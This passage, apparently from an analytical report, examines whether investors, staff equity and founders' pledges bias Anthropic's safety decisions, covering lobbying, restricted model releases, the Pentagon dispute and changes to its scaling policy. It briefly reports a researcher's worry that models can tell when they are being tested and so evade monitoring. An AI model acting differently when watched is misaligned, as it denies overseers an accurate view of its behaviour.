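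Anthropic kept its hard line on China. Days after announcing Qatar's first investment, it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude, wherever they were based. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia, which wanted to sell those chips, had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. The comparison is a good example of Anthropic offending a large backer in public, although the company also benefits from export controls because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

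But a hard line on China is weak evidence about the influence of the Gulf funds, which have no obvious reason to object to it. Anthropic's statements about data centers in the Gulf are more relevant. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei warned that less democratic governments could seize data centers on their territory and use the AI inside. He added that this worried him less than countries like China, which develop powerful AI themselves. He still raised the objection, but ranked it lower than in 2025, when Anthropic was campaigning for limits on such data centers.

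There are innocent explanations for the change in emphasis. The government had already decided to let Gulf states buy more chips, so campaigning against this had less chance of success. China also poses a greater threat than the Gulf states on Amodei's account, because it has its own AI companies. Critics would answer that this is how soft power works, since a company can learn to talk about other subjects without an investor ever asking it to.

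Anthropic's deals are easier to judge than its tone. Its announcement of the May 2026 funding round, which GIC also published, listed new computing agreements with Amazon, with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, and with SpaceX. All of these suppliers are American, and the SpaceX machines are in the Memphis area. None of the agreements gives a Gulf government control of a cluster that trains Claude, so they stay within the limit Amodei set.

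MGX has an indirect interest in one of them through its shares in SpaceX. According to Varghese, the fund's directors noted in October that SpaceX's revenue from leasing computing capacity was growing faster. Some of that revenue comes from Anthropic. The fund therefore profits when Anthropic's value rises and, in a small way, when Anthropic rents more computing capacity from SpaceX.

### Amazon and the lobbying on SB 1047

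Amazon and Google have far larger stakes than the Gulf funds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports the ownership shares that Anthropic projected in its listing documents. At the listing price, Amazon's stake would be worth about $220 billion and Google's about $205 billion. Neither stake carries ordinary voting rights. Critics claim that Amazon has nonetheless influenced Anthropic's lobbying, citing a California bill from 2024.

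The bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols, and would have let the state sue them for failing to take reasonable care. In July 2024 Anthropic sent lawmakers a letter offering support if they amended it. The company's main requests were:

- to drop most enforcement before any harm had occurred, and to focus on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes";
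- to treat the quality of a company's safety protocol as evidence when a court decides whether it was to blame for a catastrophe;
- to remove a planned state agency that would have set and enforced safety requirements;
- to narrow the protections for whistleblowers;
- to delete a rule requiring cloud companies to check the identity and purpose of customers who rent enough computing power to train a large model.

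Amazon matters because of the last request. Anthropic is a cloud customer, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have had to make these checks. One detailed critique of the company, which draws partly on unnamed sources, argues that the rule was almost irrelevant to Anthropic and that Anthropic lobbied hard against it for Amazon's sake.

Anthropic's letter proves that it asked for the deletion. Amazon's role is an inference from who would have benefited, and the critique cites no message or witness showing that Amazon requested anything. The reasons Anthropic gave were that the rule overlapped with federal requirements and had little to do with how developers keep their models safe. It may also have expected its cloud suppliers to pass on the cost of the checks, or wanted a shorter bill. Suspecting Amazon's involvement is reasonable, but confirming it would take internal documents.

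Later events weaken the argument that Anthropic was protecting Amazon. In August, lawmakers granted most of Anthropic's requests but kept a requirement for cloud companies to check these customers. Amodei then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic did not oppose the final bill, even though it had a good excuse to do so if protecting Amazon was a major aim. But it did not formally support the bill either, which critics say let it tell Amazon one thing and the AI safety community another. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

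A better test is the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress was considering in June 2025, because Anthropic and its backers wanted opposite things. According to the Financial Times, lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times. At the time, Amazon and Google were Anthropic's two largest outside investors and its main suppliers of computing power. His opposition makes it unlikely that Anthropic takes its policy positions from Amazon, but it does not rule out influence on smaller matters, such as a technical clause that few people would notice.

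### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic took friendlier positions on two state bills in 2025, though it began by criticizing one of them.

| Bill | Main requirements | Anthropic's position | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | Safety protocols, outside audits, state lawsuits, checks on cloud customers | Asked for major changes, then judged the benefits likely greater than the costs | Vetoed, September 2024 |
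| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protections | Endorsed it before the final vote | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Criticized it in June 2025, welcomed the final version | Signed after changes, December 2025 |

SB 53 resembled what Anthropic had wanted a year earlier. Companies must write and publish their own safety frameworks, but no agency tells them what to include. Anthropic went further than it had in 2024 by accepting that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its published framework, even if nobody has been harmed. Anthropic endorsed the bill within a week of announcing Qatar's investment, so the investment had no visible effect on that decision.

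Supporting SB 53 required fairly little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy and reports on its models. The law may even have helped Anthropic by requiring less careful rivals to do similar work. It contained no rule on checking cloud customers, so it does not settle the dispute about Amazon.

Anthropic's lobbying on the RAISE Act looks worse. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned publicly that the bill might impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, which excluded nearly every small company. Assemblyman Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, called parts of Clark's statement misleading. He said that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations and that Clark was repeating an industry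 talking point.

Clark's mistake favored Anthropic, one of the few companies the bill would have covered. It could have been careless reading, motivated reasoning or a deliberate tactic, and the public exchange is not enough to tell which. By December, Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53, and Anthropic welcomed the result.

On all three bills, Anthropic was more willing to accept duties to disclose than duties to satisfy a regulator. That preference would suit any frontier company, with or without large backers. It also predates the Gulf money, so investors are a poor explanation for it. Anthropic later proposed letting governments block dangerous deployments, which goes well beyond disclosure and does not fit the pattern.

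### What backers can do without votes

Investors without votes can still influence a company that needs something from them. In 2025, Amodei identified the hope of future investment as one source of such influence. It now gives the Gulf funds much less influence over Anthropic, which has large reserves and can sell shares to the public.

Amazon and Google have more leverage because they attached conditions to their money. According to the trading platform Webull, Amazon had invested $13 billion by 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie its funding to revenue targets and Amazon could tie its funding to units of computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contracts. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*,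 explains that Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing, which left another $10 billion of conditional financing.

Such conditions can make it more expensive to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a backer such as Google owes Anthropic $10 billion once quarterly revenue reaches $20 billion, and that Anthropic expects to reach this target with a new model. Delaying the model by three months for safety tests would then postpone the $10 billion, in addition to losing the $3.4 billion of sales in the earlier example. The contract would have this effect even if nobody at Google mentioned safety or knew about the tests.

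Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, lender and shareholder. It leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash, at 9% interest compounded quarterly. A debt of $10 billion would grow to about $14.3 billion in four years if Anthropic paid nothing back. The arrangement makes it easier to rent equipment now, but Anthropic would have a larger debt to repay during a pause in a few years' time. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing.

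The cloud companies also control an important route to customers. According to EconoTimes, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, up from 11% in 2023. That is more than $14 billion of roughly $33 billion in revenue. The marketplaces bill the customers and pass on the money after taking a fee. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

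Using these levers against Anthropic would be costly, though. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, nearly four times its total investment. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing power or removed Claude from its marketplace, it would damage one of its most valuable assets and annoy its customers. The three largest cloud companies all offer Claude, so many buyers could switch providers. Threats over smaller matters, such as prices or which customers get scarce chips first, are more credible.

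The backers also have different interests in how fast Anthropic moves. Amazon loses if Anthropic delays a model, both as a shareholder and as a seller of computing power. Google loses in the same ways, but some of Anthropic's customers might move to its Gemini models. MGX also owns shares in OpenAI and in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, so it would recover part of its loss if customers moved to OpenAI or xAI. An agreement to slow the whole industry, which Amodei now wants, would hurt MGX more than a delay by Anthropic alone, because all three investments would suffer at once.

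## Staff equity, founders' wealth and donation pledges

Anthropic's outside investors have few votes, but the people who train, test and release its models own shares in it. The listing turned those shares into very large fortunes, so the argument that personal wealth biases judgment applies most directly to staff. Many of them have pledged to give away much of the money, which defenders see as a safeguard, but donors can want the share price to rise as much as anyone else.

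### How staff earn and sell shares

Anthropic pays its staff partly in equity, mainly as stock options and restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share's value on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share. Both belong to the employee only once they vest, and anyone who leaves loses whatever has not vested. New employees must stay six months before any equity vests, according to Axios' *Scoop*, an article about a researcher who left after four months.

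Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other awards. An average option let its holder buy a share worth $83 at the listing for $2.91. At the listing price, the options and other awards were worth about $235 billion in total. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, which makes an average of about $44 million each, although some of the awards probably belong to people who have left. Individual holdings vary widely, and Cameron cites estimates that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million each and that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million.

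Before the listing, staff had few chances to sell shares. In May 2025 Anthropic bought back shares at a $61.5 billion valuation, and eligible employees could sell up to 20% of their holdings. The shares they sold would have been worth many times more at the listing. One employee believed that many colleagues had used the proceeds of such sales to exercise more options, so that they could donate more later. If so, the sales did little to make those colleagues less dependent on the share price.

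Companies that go public usually stop insiders from selling for several months to keep heavy selling from pushing down the price. Anthropic's restrictions end in stages. On the first day of trading, current and former staff, along with directors and officers who are not founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) puts the limit at 10% of the group's restricted holdings. More shares become eligible for sale on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results, though not all of these belong to staff.

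This schedule gives employees a particular reason to dislike bad news over the winter. A manager who sees a worrying test result in early December might be tempted to put off the follow-up until after the 15th. Amodei, however, announced the delay in training on 30 November, about two weeks before the next release of shares.

### What the founders own

The founders' stakes are far larger than those of ordinary employees. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the founders' holdings at the end of September, using figures from the S-1. The values below use the listing price and ignore the small cost of exercising options.

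| Co-founder | Shares, options and units (millions) | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tom Brown | 244.2 | $20.3 billion |
| Chris Olah | 242.9 | $20.2 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242.4 | $20.1 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242.3 | $20.1 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241.4 | $20.0 billion |
| Dario Amodei | 240.6 | $20.0 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 231.8 | $19.2 billion |

Together they own roughly 10% of the company. An eighth person, Benjamin Mann, has been at Anthropic since it began and is often called a co-founder, but he is not a member of the Founder LLC, and the S-1 does not disclose his stake.

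Unusually, Anthropic's seven founders hold equal stakes, so none has a small enough stake to act as a disinterested check on the others. Olah, for example, leads research into what happens inside AI models, which may one day provide the clearest evidence that a model is dangerous. He has as much to lose from a fall in the share price as the chief executive.

Vesting matters much less to the founders than to new employees. According to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026), Dario and Daniela Amodei each received about 2.9 million restricted stock units in 2026, which vest quarterly over several years if they stay. At the listing price, each grant is worth about $244 million, little more than 1% of what its recipient already owns. They could resign and keep nearly all their equity, so their conflict of interest comes from the shares they already have.

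Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, or 1.4% of their holdings. They sold at the listing price, before the shares fell below it, and kept almost everything, which weakens the case in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026) that the sales are a bad sign. The small sales don't prove great confidence either, because the founders also agreed to limits on selling. Tangermann reports that they can sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results.

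### Which pledges are binding

All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to charitable causes. At the listing price, the pledges would total about $112 billion and leave each founder with around $4 billion. The S-1 describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A founder could therefore back out without breaching a contract, though doing so would break a public promise.

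Dario Amodei has begun giving away his shares, putting 4.6 million of them, worth about $380 million at the listing, into donor-advised funds. Donors to these charitable accounts can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. The donated shares are about 2% of what he would otherwise own.

ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company has separately pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. This pledge is firmer because, according to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing. The fund could support nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. But it does almost nothing to reduce conflicts of interest, because every shareholder owns a slightly smaller part of the company and still gains when the share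 price rises, as does the fund.

Employees can also pledge shares to charity, and Anthropic matches what they give. Employees in online discussions have described two versions of the program. People who joined before about mid-2024 can pledge up to half of their equity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one. Later recruits can pledge up to a quarter, which Anthropic matches one for one. An early employee who pledged the full half called the pledge legally binding. Other shareholders pay for the match. Weinberg drew attention to this cost before the listing in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

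### Why a donor still wants the price to rise

Suppose that an early employee and a later one each have 100,000 shares, and that both pledge the maximum.

| | Early employee | Later employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares pledged | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares kept | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Personal loss if the price falls by $10 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Charities' loss if the price falls by $10 | $2 million | $500,000 |

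Without a pledge, each employee would lose $1 million if the price fell by $10. The pledge halves the early employee's personal loss, but her chosen charities would lose $2 million. If she values a dollar for them a quarter as much as a dollar for herself, their loss counts as another $500,000 to her, and she has as much at stake as before. If she values it more, the pledge has increased her interest in the share price. For the later employee, the break-even point is half.

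Great personal wealth may make money less of an incentive, since someone with $40 million can already buy most of what she wants. This is much less true of donors, because a second $10 million pays for almost as many malaria nets or safety researchers as the first. An employee who plans to give her money away may therefore mind a fall in the share price more than a rich colleague who plans to keep hers, and she can tell herself that her motive is noble. Many of the charities likely to receive this money work on AI safety, and some comment on Anthropic.

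The pledges still help in one respect, because a founder who wants to save lives should also care about the lives a catastrophe would take. A purely selfish founder might accept a small risk of catastrophe for a larger fortune. But a founder who sincerely believes that his donations will do enormous good has an altruistic motive to underestimate the risk.

Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of his shares and still help decide how the Founder LLC votes. In principle, such a donation would be an improvement, because the people in charge would have much less to gain. However, the remaining 2% of a $20 billion stake would still be worth $400 million. The founders' incentives would also change only once they had given the shares away, and they have not said when they will do that.

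### Whether people who judge safety should own shares

Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. Under his post about the move, readers and Anthropic employees argued over whether someone in such a job should accept equity.

One critic thought that nobody should lose a fortune by finding a model unsafe, and called refusing equity one of the most basic precautions. Another reader wondered whether anyone whom money could sway when human survival was at stake was right for the job. The critic replied that the choice would seldom be so stark. Researchers can measure so little of the risk, the critic argued, that no single decision will obviously threaten humanity, and even honorable people rationalize when the facts are unclear.

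Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He worried that equity could distort how he read the evidence, and that he might read it correctly and still want something bad for the world. He thought both problems were worst among the company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence.

He accepted the equity anyway, for the time being. He could donate much of it, but he was open about also considering his own security, his family and his freedom to choose future work. He planned to live in a way that would let him comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and to reconsider if his role changed. He wrote in his post that no company, including his new employer, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. But he wrote this before he started, so what he says once he has valuable shares will be a better test of his independence.

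The early employee who had pledged half of their equity said in the discussion that they often argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money, and had never noticed their shares affecting what they said. A reader objected that people are unaware of many influences on their decisions. The experiments on paid advisers support this objection, because those advisers badly underestimated their own bias. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

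The employee's stronger argument was that refusing shares would remove only the selfish part of their interest in Anthropic's success. Their colleagues own vastly more shares and want to fund similar causes, so even without any equity, the employee would have had nearly the same altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

The employee also thought that friends, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge distorted their thinking far more than equity did. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor interviewed by ABC News, similarly describes Silicon Valley as an echo chamber of people who believe they are doing good. The mock trials, in which law students adopted their side's view within an hour, suggest that the employee could be right. Even so, the presence of social bias doesn't justify keeping the financial one. Another commenter accepted that colleagues might have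 more influence than money, and concluded that safety staff should refuse equity and also plan for the effects of spending all day with people who agree with them.

Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff in cash while matching their colleagues' total pay. He worried that if they were paid less, good researchers who also care about money would move to jobs making models more capable. Full cash pay looks affordable now. In a hypothetical case, giving 200 safety evaluators an extra $2 million each per year in place of equity would cost Anthropic $400 million, or about 0.6% of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. But the evaluators would still report to executives with $20 billion stakes, so the change would do more to protect safety evaluations from financial bias than to protect the decision about whether to slow down.

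### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had joined Anthropic from OpenAI, gave up his equity in September 2026 when he resigned after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. In a post on X, he warned that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and added that this was not a marketing stunt. The post drew more than 115 million views. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

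He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he warned about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He feared that a company under that pressure would skip steps in overseeing its models. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, because they can now tell when researchers are testing them. Inside the company, he sometimes sensed an excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China that helped justify pushing ahead.

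This last observation fits motivated reasoning, but the motive Coxon described was fear of rivals more than greed. An employee convinced that OpenAI would be worse has a reason to discount warnings about Claude even if she owns no shares. Coxon's account also supports the structural argument, because he expected pressure to change the behavior of people he had no particular complaint about.

His statement that he had seen no compromise on safety is good but limited evidence in Anthropic's favor. He had just left in protest and had no shares in the company, so he had little reason to defend it. But four months is a short time, and one researcher sees only part of a company with thousands of employees.

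Coxon's remaining equity in OpenAI, his former employer, gives little reason to doubt him. A scandal that hurt only Anthropic might have helped OpenAI, but he warned about the whole industry, and a general slowdown would probably have made his shares less valuable.

One resignation shows that unvested equity does not keep everyone from leaving, but it tells us very little about how many others stay because of it. Someone with the same doubts might wait two months for her first shares to vest, feel more settled by then, and stay for the next batch, and outsiders would never hear about it. If the people most troubled by the risks tend to leave, the remaining staff will also be more comfortable with those risks on average, whether or not money has changed anyone's mind.

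### The revolt at OpenAI

The best-known case of AI staff acting together over who controls their company happened at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. At the time, investors were preparing to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and many employees risked losing the chance to sell their shares.

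Money must have mattered to some of the staff. Microsoft had also offered to match their pay, which made the threat much easier to carry out. But they had other good reasons to be angry. The board said only that Altman had not been consistently candid and gave no examples, so they could not assess its explanation. Employees who admired him saw a company they had spent years building nearly collapse over a weekend. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the letter. He knew about the share sale when he voted, so the money alone does not explain why he changed his mind.

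So many people signed that the signatures do little to distinguish these motives. People who wanted to sell shares, were loyal to Altman or thought the directors incompetent would all have signed, and others with no strong view might have signed to avoid standing out. It would be more informative to know whether recent recruits with little to sell signed as quickly as people with millions at stake. Signing also did not imply support for building AI faster, since many of the safety researchers who later left OpenAI had probably signed too, and the board had not presented the dismissal as a decision about pace.

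Anthropic's staff have much more money at stake. If a long pause cut the share price by 20% from the listing price, the awards that Cameron describes would lose about $48 billion, or some $9 million per employee. Mowshowitz points out that employees and founders together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives staff a formal way to resist a pause. But Anthropic's shares already trade on a stock exchange, so staff could still sell them during a pause, though for less. Many staff also joined because they were concerned about safety, and more than 500 signed the July letter on pacing. They might accept a pause that cost them millions if they understood the reasons for it, which OpenAI's employees never got the chance to do.

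## What Anthropic did when caution was costly

Anthropic has turned away customers, held back models and defied the US government, losing something each time. It has also withdrawn a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind, and it has overtaken rivals that some early backers expected it to stay behind. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, listed nine decisions that made him doubt the company. Amodei answered with nine others that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, as Constantin reported. The two men agree on most of the facts, so the useful question is which of these decisions a biased company would have made differently.

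### What bias would look like

Financial bias should show in when a company is cautious, and counting its cautious decisions is not much help in detecting it. An unbiased company would still release most of its models, because most would be safe enough to sell. Customers and recruits like a careful supplier, so even a biased company would turn down some business.

An unbiased company should become more cautious as the danger grows. It would still consider costs, since revenue pays for safety research, but it would stop a launch after a serious warning even if stopping was expensive. If the company were biased, it would become less cautious as caution became more expensive. Its managers might be strict about a few customers, then find reasons to doubt the evidence when a whole model was at stake.

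A company biased by financial incentives and an unbiased one would both revise their safety rules as they learned more. The biased company would tend to loosen a rule shortly before it would have delayed or blocked a launch, and would rarely discover that a rule had been too weak.

An unbiased company might protect its training runs much as a biased one would if it believed that stopping alone would let less careful rivals take the lead. A decision about training is therefore most informative about bias when rivals could not have gained much from a delay, or when the company delayed even though they could.

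### From second-best models to the frontier

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Core Views*, the company chose to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". Claude went on general sale in March 2023, by which time the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

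Nobody can say how much the delay cost Anthropic. It may have been the company's most expensive decision, because ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI. But hardly anyone in 2022 expected a chatbot to be so popular, so Anthropic's leaders did not know how much they were giving up. They also ran a small research company with little ability to serve millions of users. The decision is good evidence of what the founders wanted before they were rich, but much weaker evidence about a listed company with thousands of employees.

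Some early backers took this restraint for a policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who invested in Anthropic, left a conversation with Amodei believing that the company had committed not to advance the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but sell only "second-best" ones, and would wait for someone else to go first. Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, reportedly had the same impression, but only one critic has published this.

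Gwern thought the first two generations of Claude fit such a policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and presented as better than its competitors, did not fit it. Many of Anthropic's later models have also advanced the frontier.

Several employees have said that staying behind the frontier was a priority for a time, not a commitment. No public document contains such a promise, and Anthropic warned in *Core Views* that "excessive caution" could leave careful researchers with models far behind the best. But two or three people report hearing much the same promise, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely, although they knew many of the same people and may have influenced one another's memories.

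Amodei's later explanation is consistent with an honest change of mind. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full, he wrote that a race to the top works far better for a company at the frontier, and called this "one lesson I've learned repeatedly". He could have learned it only if he had once been less sure of it. Even if he did change his mind honestly, critics can still complain that he did not tell the people who had relied on his earlier view.

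The commercial explanation is also strong, because a company that sells only second-best models would struggle to charge high prices or raise billions of dollars. The reversal directly affected the pace of development, it favored Anthropic's finances, and the company did not announce it, all of which one would expect from a biased company. An unbiased company might have made the same choice after discovering how little influence it had from second place, but it would have had no obvious reason to keep quiet about it.

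### The restricted release of Mythos

Two years later, Anthropic held back a model that was ahead of its rivals. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Before then, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. The models were so good at attacking software that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before a general release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

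Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, even though Mythos was off general sale for most of that period, so the delay evidently did little visible damage. But revenue might have grown even faster without it. If Mythos would have added a tenth to that quarter's $11.56 billion, the delay cost about $1.2 billion in revenue.

According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead in this skill therefore lasted about eight months at most, and the company withheld Mythos from the public for four of those months.

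Anthropic had commercial reasons to wait. It was short of computing power and might have struggled to serve a large new model to all its customers. A model too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of attention. And if criminals had used Claude to shut down a hospital, the lawsuits and new regulations could have cost Anthropic more than it would have earned from four months of sales.

The danger was also unusually easy to see. A model either breaks into a test system or doesn't, so there is less room for bias than in judging its hidden goals.

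The restriction applied to customers, but Anthropic's own engineers could presumably keep using Mythos to help build its successors. The four-month delay may therefore have slowed the spread of a dangerous skill without slowing Anthropic's research.

### Chinese-owned companies and the Pentagon

Anthropic has also given up revenue from particular customers. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership, saying that Chinese law can force them to share data and cooperate with the intelligence services. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $5 billion a year when the ban began, so if his figure was for a year, the ban cost roughly 5% to 10% of sales.

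That is a real sacrifice, but the ban also protected Anthropic from competitors by making it harder for Chinese AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. It pleased American politicians who wanted to be tough on China, too.

Amodei's list also includes the limits on what Claude will say about biology. They are so strict that biologists joke about them, and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

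The dispute with the Pentagon was riskier. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted them removed. Amodei argued that AI still makes too many mistakes to be trusted to kill people without human control. In February 2026, after he refused to back down, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labeled it a supply chain risk, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

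The contract was worth only about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mathews's *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026). The label was the greater threat because it could have forced every company that does business with the Pentagon to stop using Claude. The State and Treasury departments said they would stop using it too. Anthropic argued in court that the government's ban could cost it billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

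Investors disagreed about what Anthropic should do. Of the six Mathews interviewed, some supported the company and others thought it unrealistic or wrong. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth and reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side. Two other investors, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted fellow shareholders to look for a way out. Anthropic still did not accept the Pentagon's terms, which is fairly good evidence that its investors cannot easily overrule its leaders on a matter of principle.

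The refusal turned out to be popular. Claude became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Android app stores, and Anthropic gained more new users on one Monday than on any previous day. One investor summed up the result as "Contracts lost but millions of supporters won". But Amodei could not have counted on this when he refused, and a president willing to punish the company could have harmed it far more than the new users could make up for.

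Anthropic has won only a partial victory in court. Judge Rita Lin paused the ban in March and struck down the Pentagon's designation in August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and wrote that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). In September, however, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defense work.

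Anthropic's leaders accepted a large and uncertain loss in this dispute, which counts against the idea that they always choose whatever makes the most money. But they were deciding how a customer could use a finished model. They did not have to conclude that their next model was too dangerous to build, and the dispute did not slow its development.

### How the Responsible Scaling Policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before continuing training.

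Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. Critics object most to four changes:

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing for a pause | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" (2023) | Absent since October 2024 |
| Planning the next tests | "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" (2023) | "decided not to maintain" this commitment (March 2025) |
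| Theft by insiders | ASL-3 security excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | ASL-3 security excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders (May 2025) |
| Continuing without safeguards | A commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" (2024) | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", said of the safeguards Anthropic recommends to the industry (2026) |

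The promise to prepare for a pause is the most relevant to financial incentives, because a company that arranges its finances so it can pause has less reason to misjudge whether it should. Anthropic dropped this promise without mentioning it in the list of notable changes for October 2024, and has since committed to $900.9 billion of future spending. Its reserves would cover a short pause today, but that is because investors are enthusiastic about the company, and Anthropic no longer publicly commits to preparing for a pause.

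Anthropic did explain the next change, though late. In March 2025, it said that defining each level's tests in advance added unnecessary complexity because dangerous abilities do not develop in neat groups. Critics point out that Anthropic had already dropped its commitment to do so in October 2024.

The timing of the change on insiders looks worst, because Anthropic made it about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who has worked with Anthropic, thought it might be a significant reduction in the required security. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that bypassed the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible, but a company with no launch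 planned would have had more time to test it.

The same launch also provides evidence in Anthropic's favor. The company applied the stricter safeguards even though it was unsure whether its model had reached the threshold for biological weapons, and it could have used that uncertainty as an excuse not to.

The largest change came in February 2026, the same month as the Pentagon dispute. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed itself to pausing if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain. Under the new one, it separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

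- Tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or rivals to act.
- The US government had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety.
- Some of the strictest safeguards were impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

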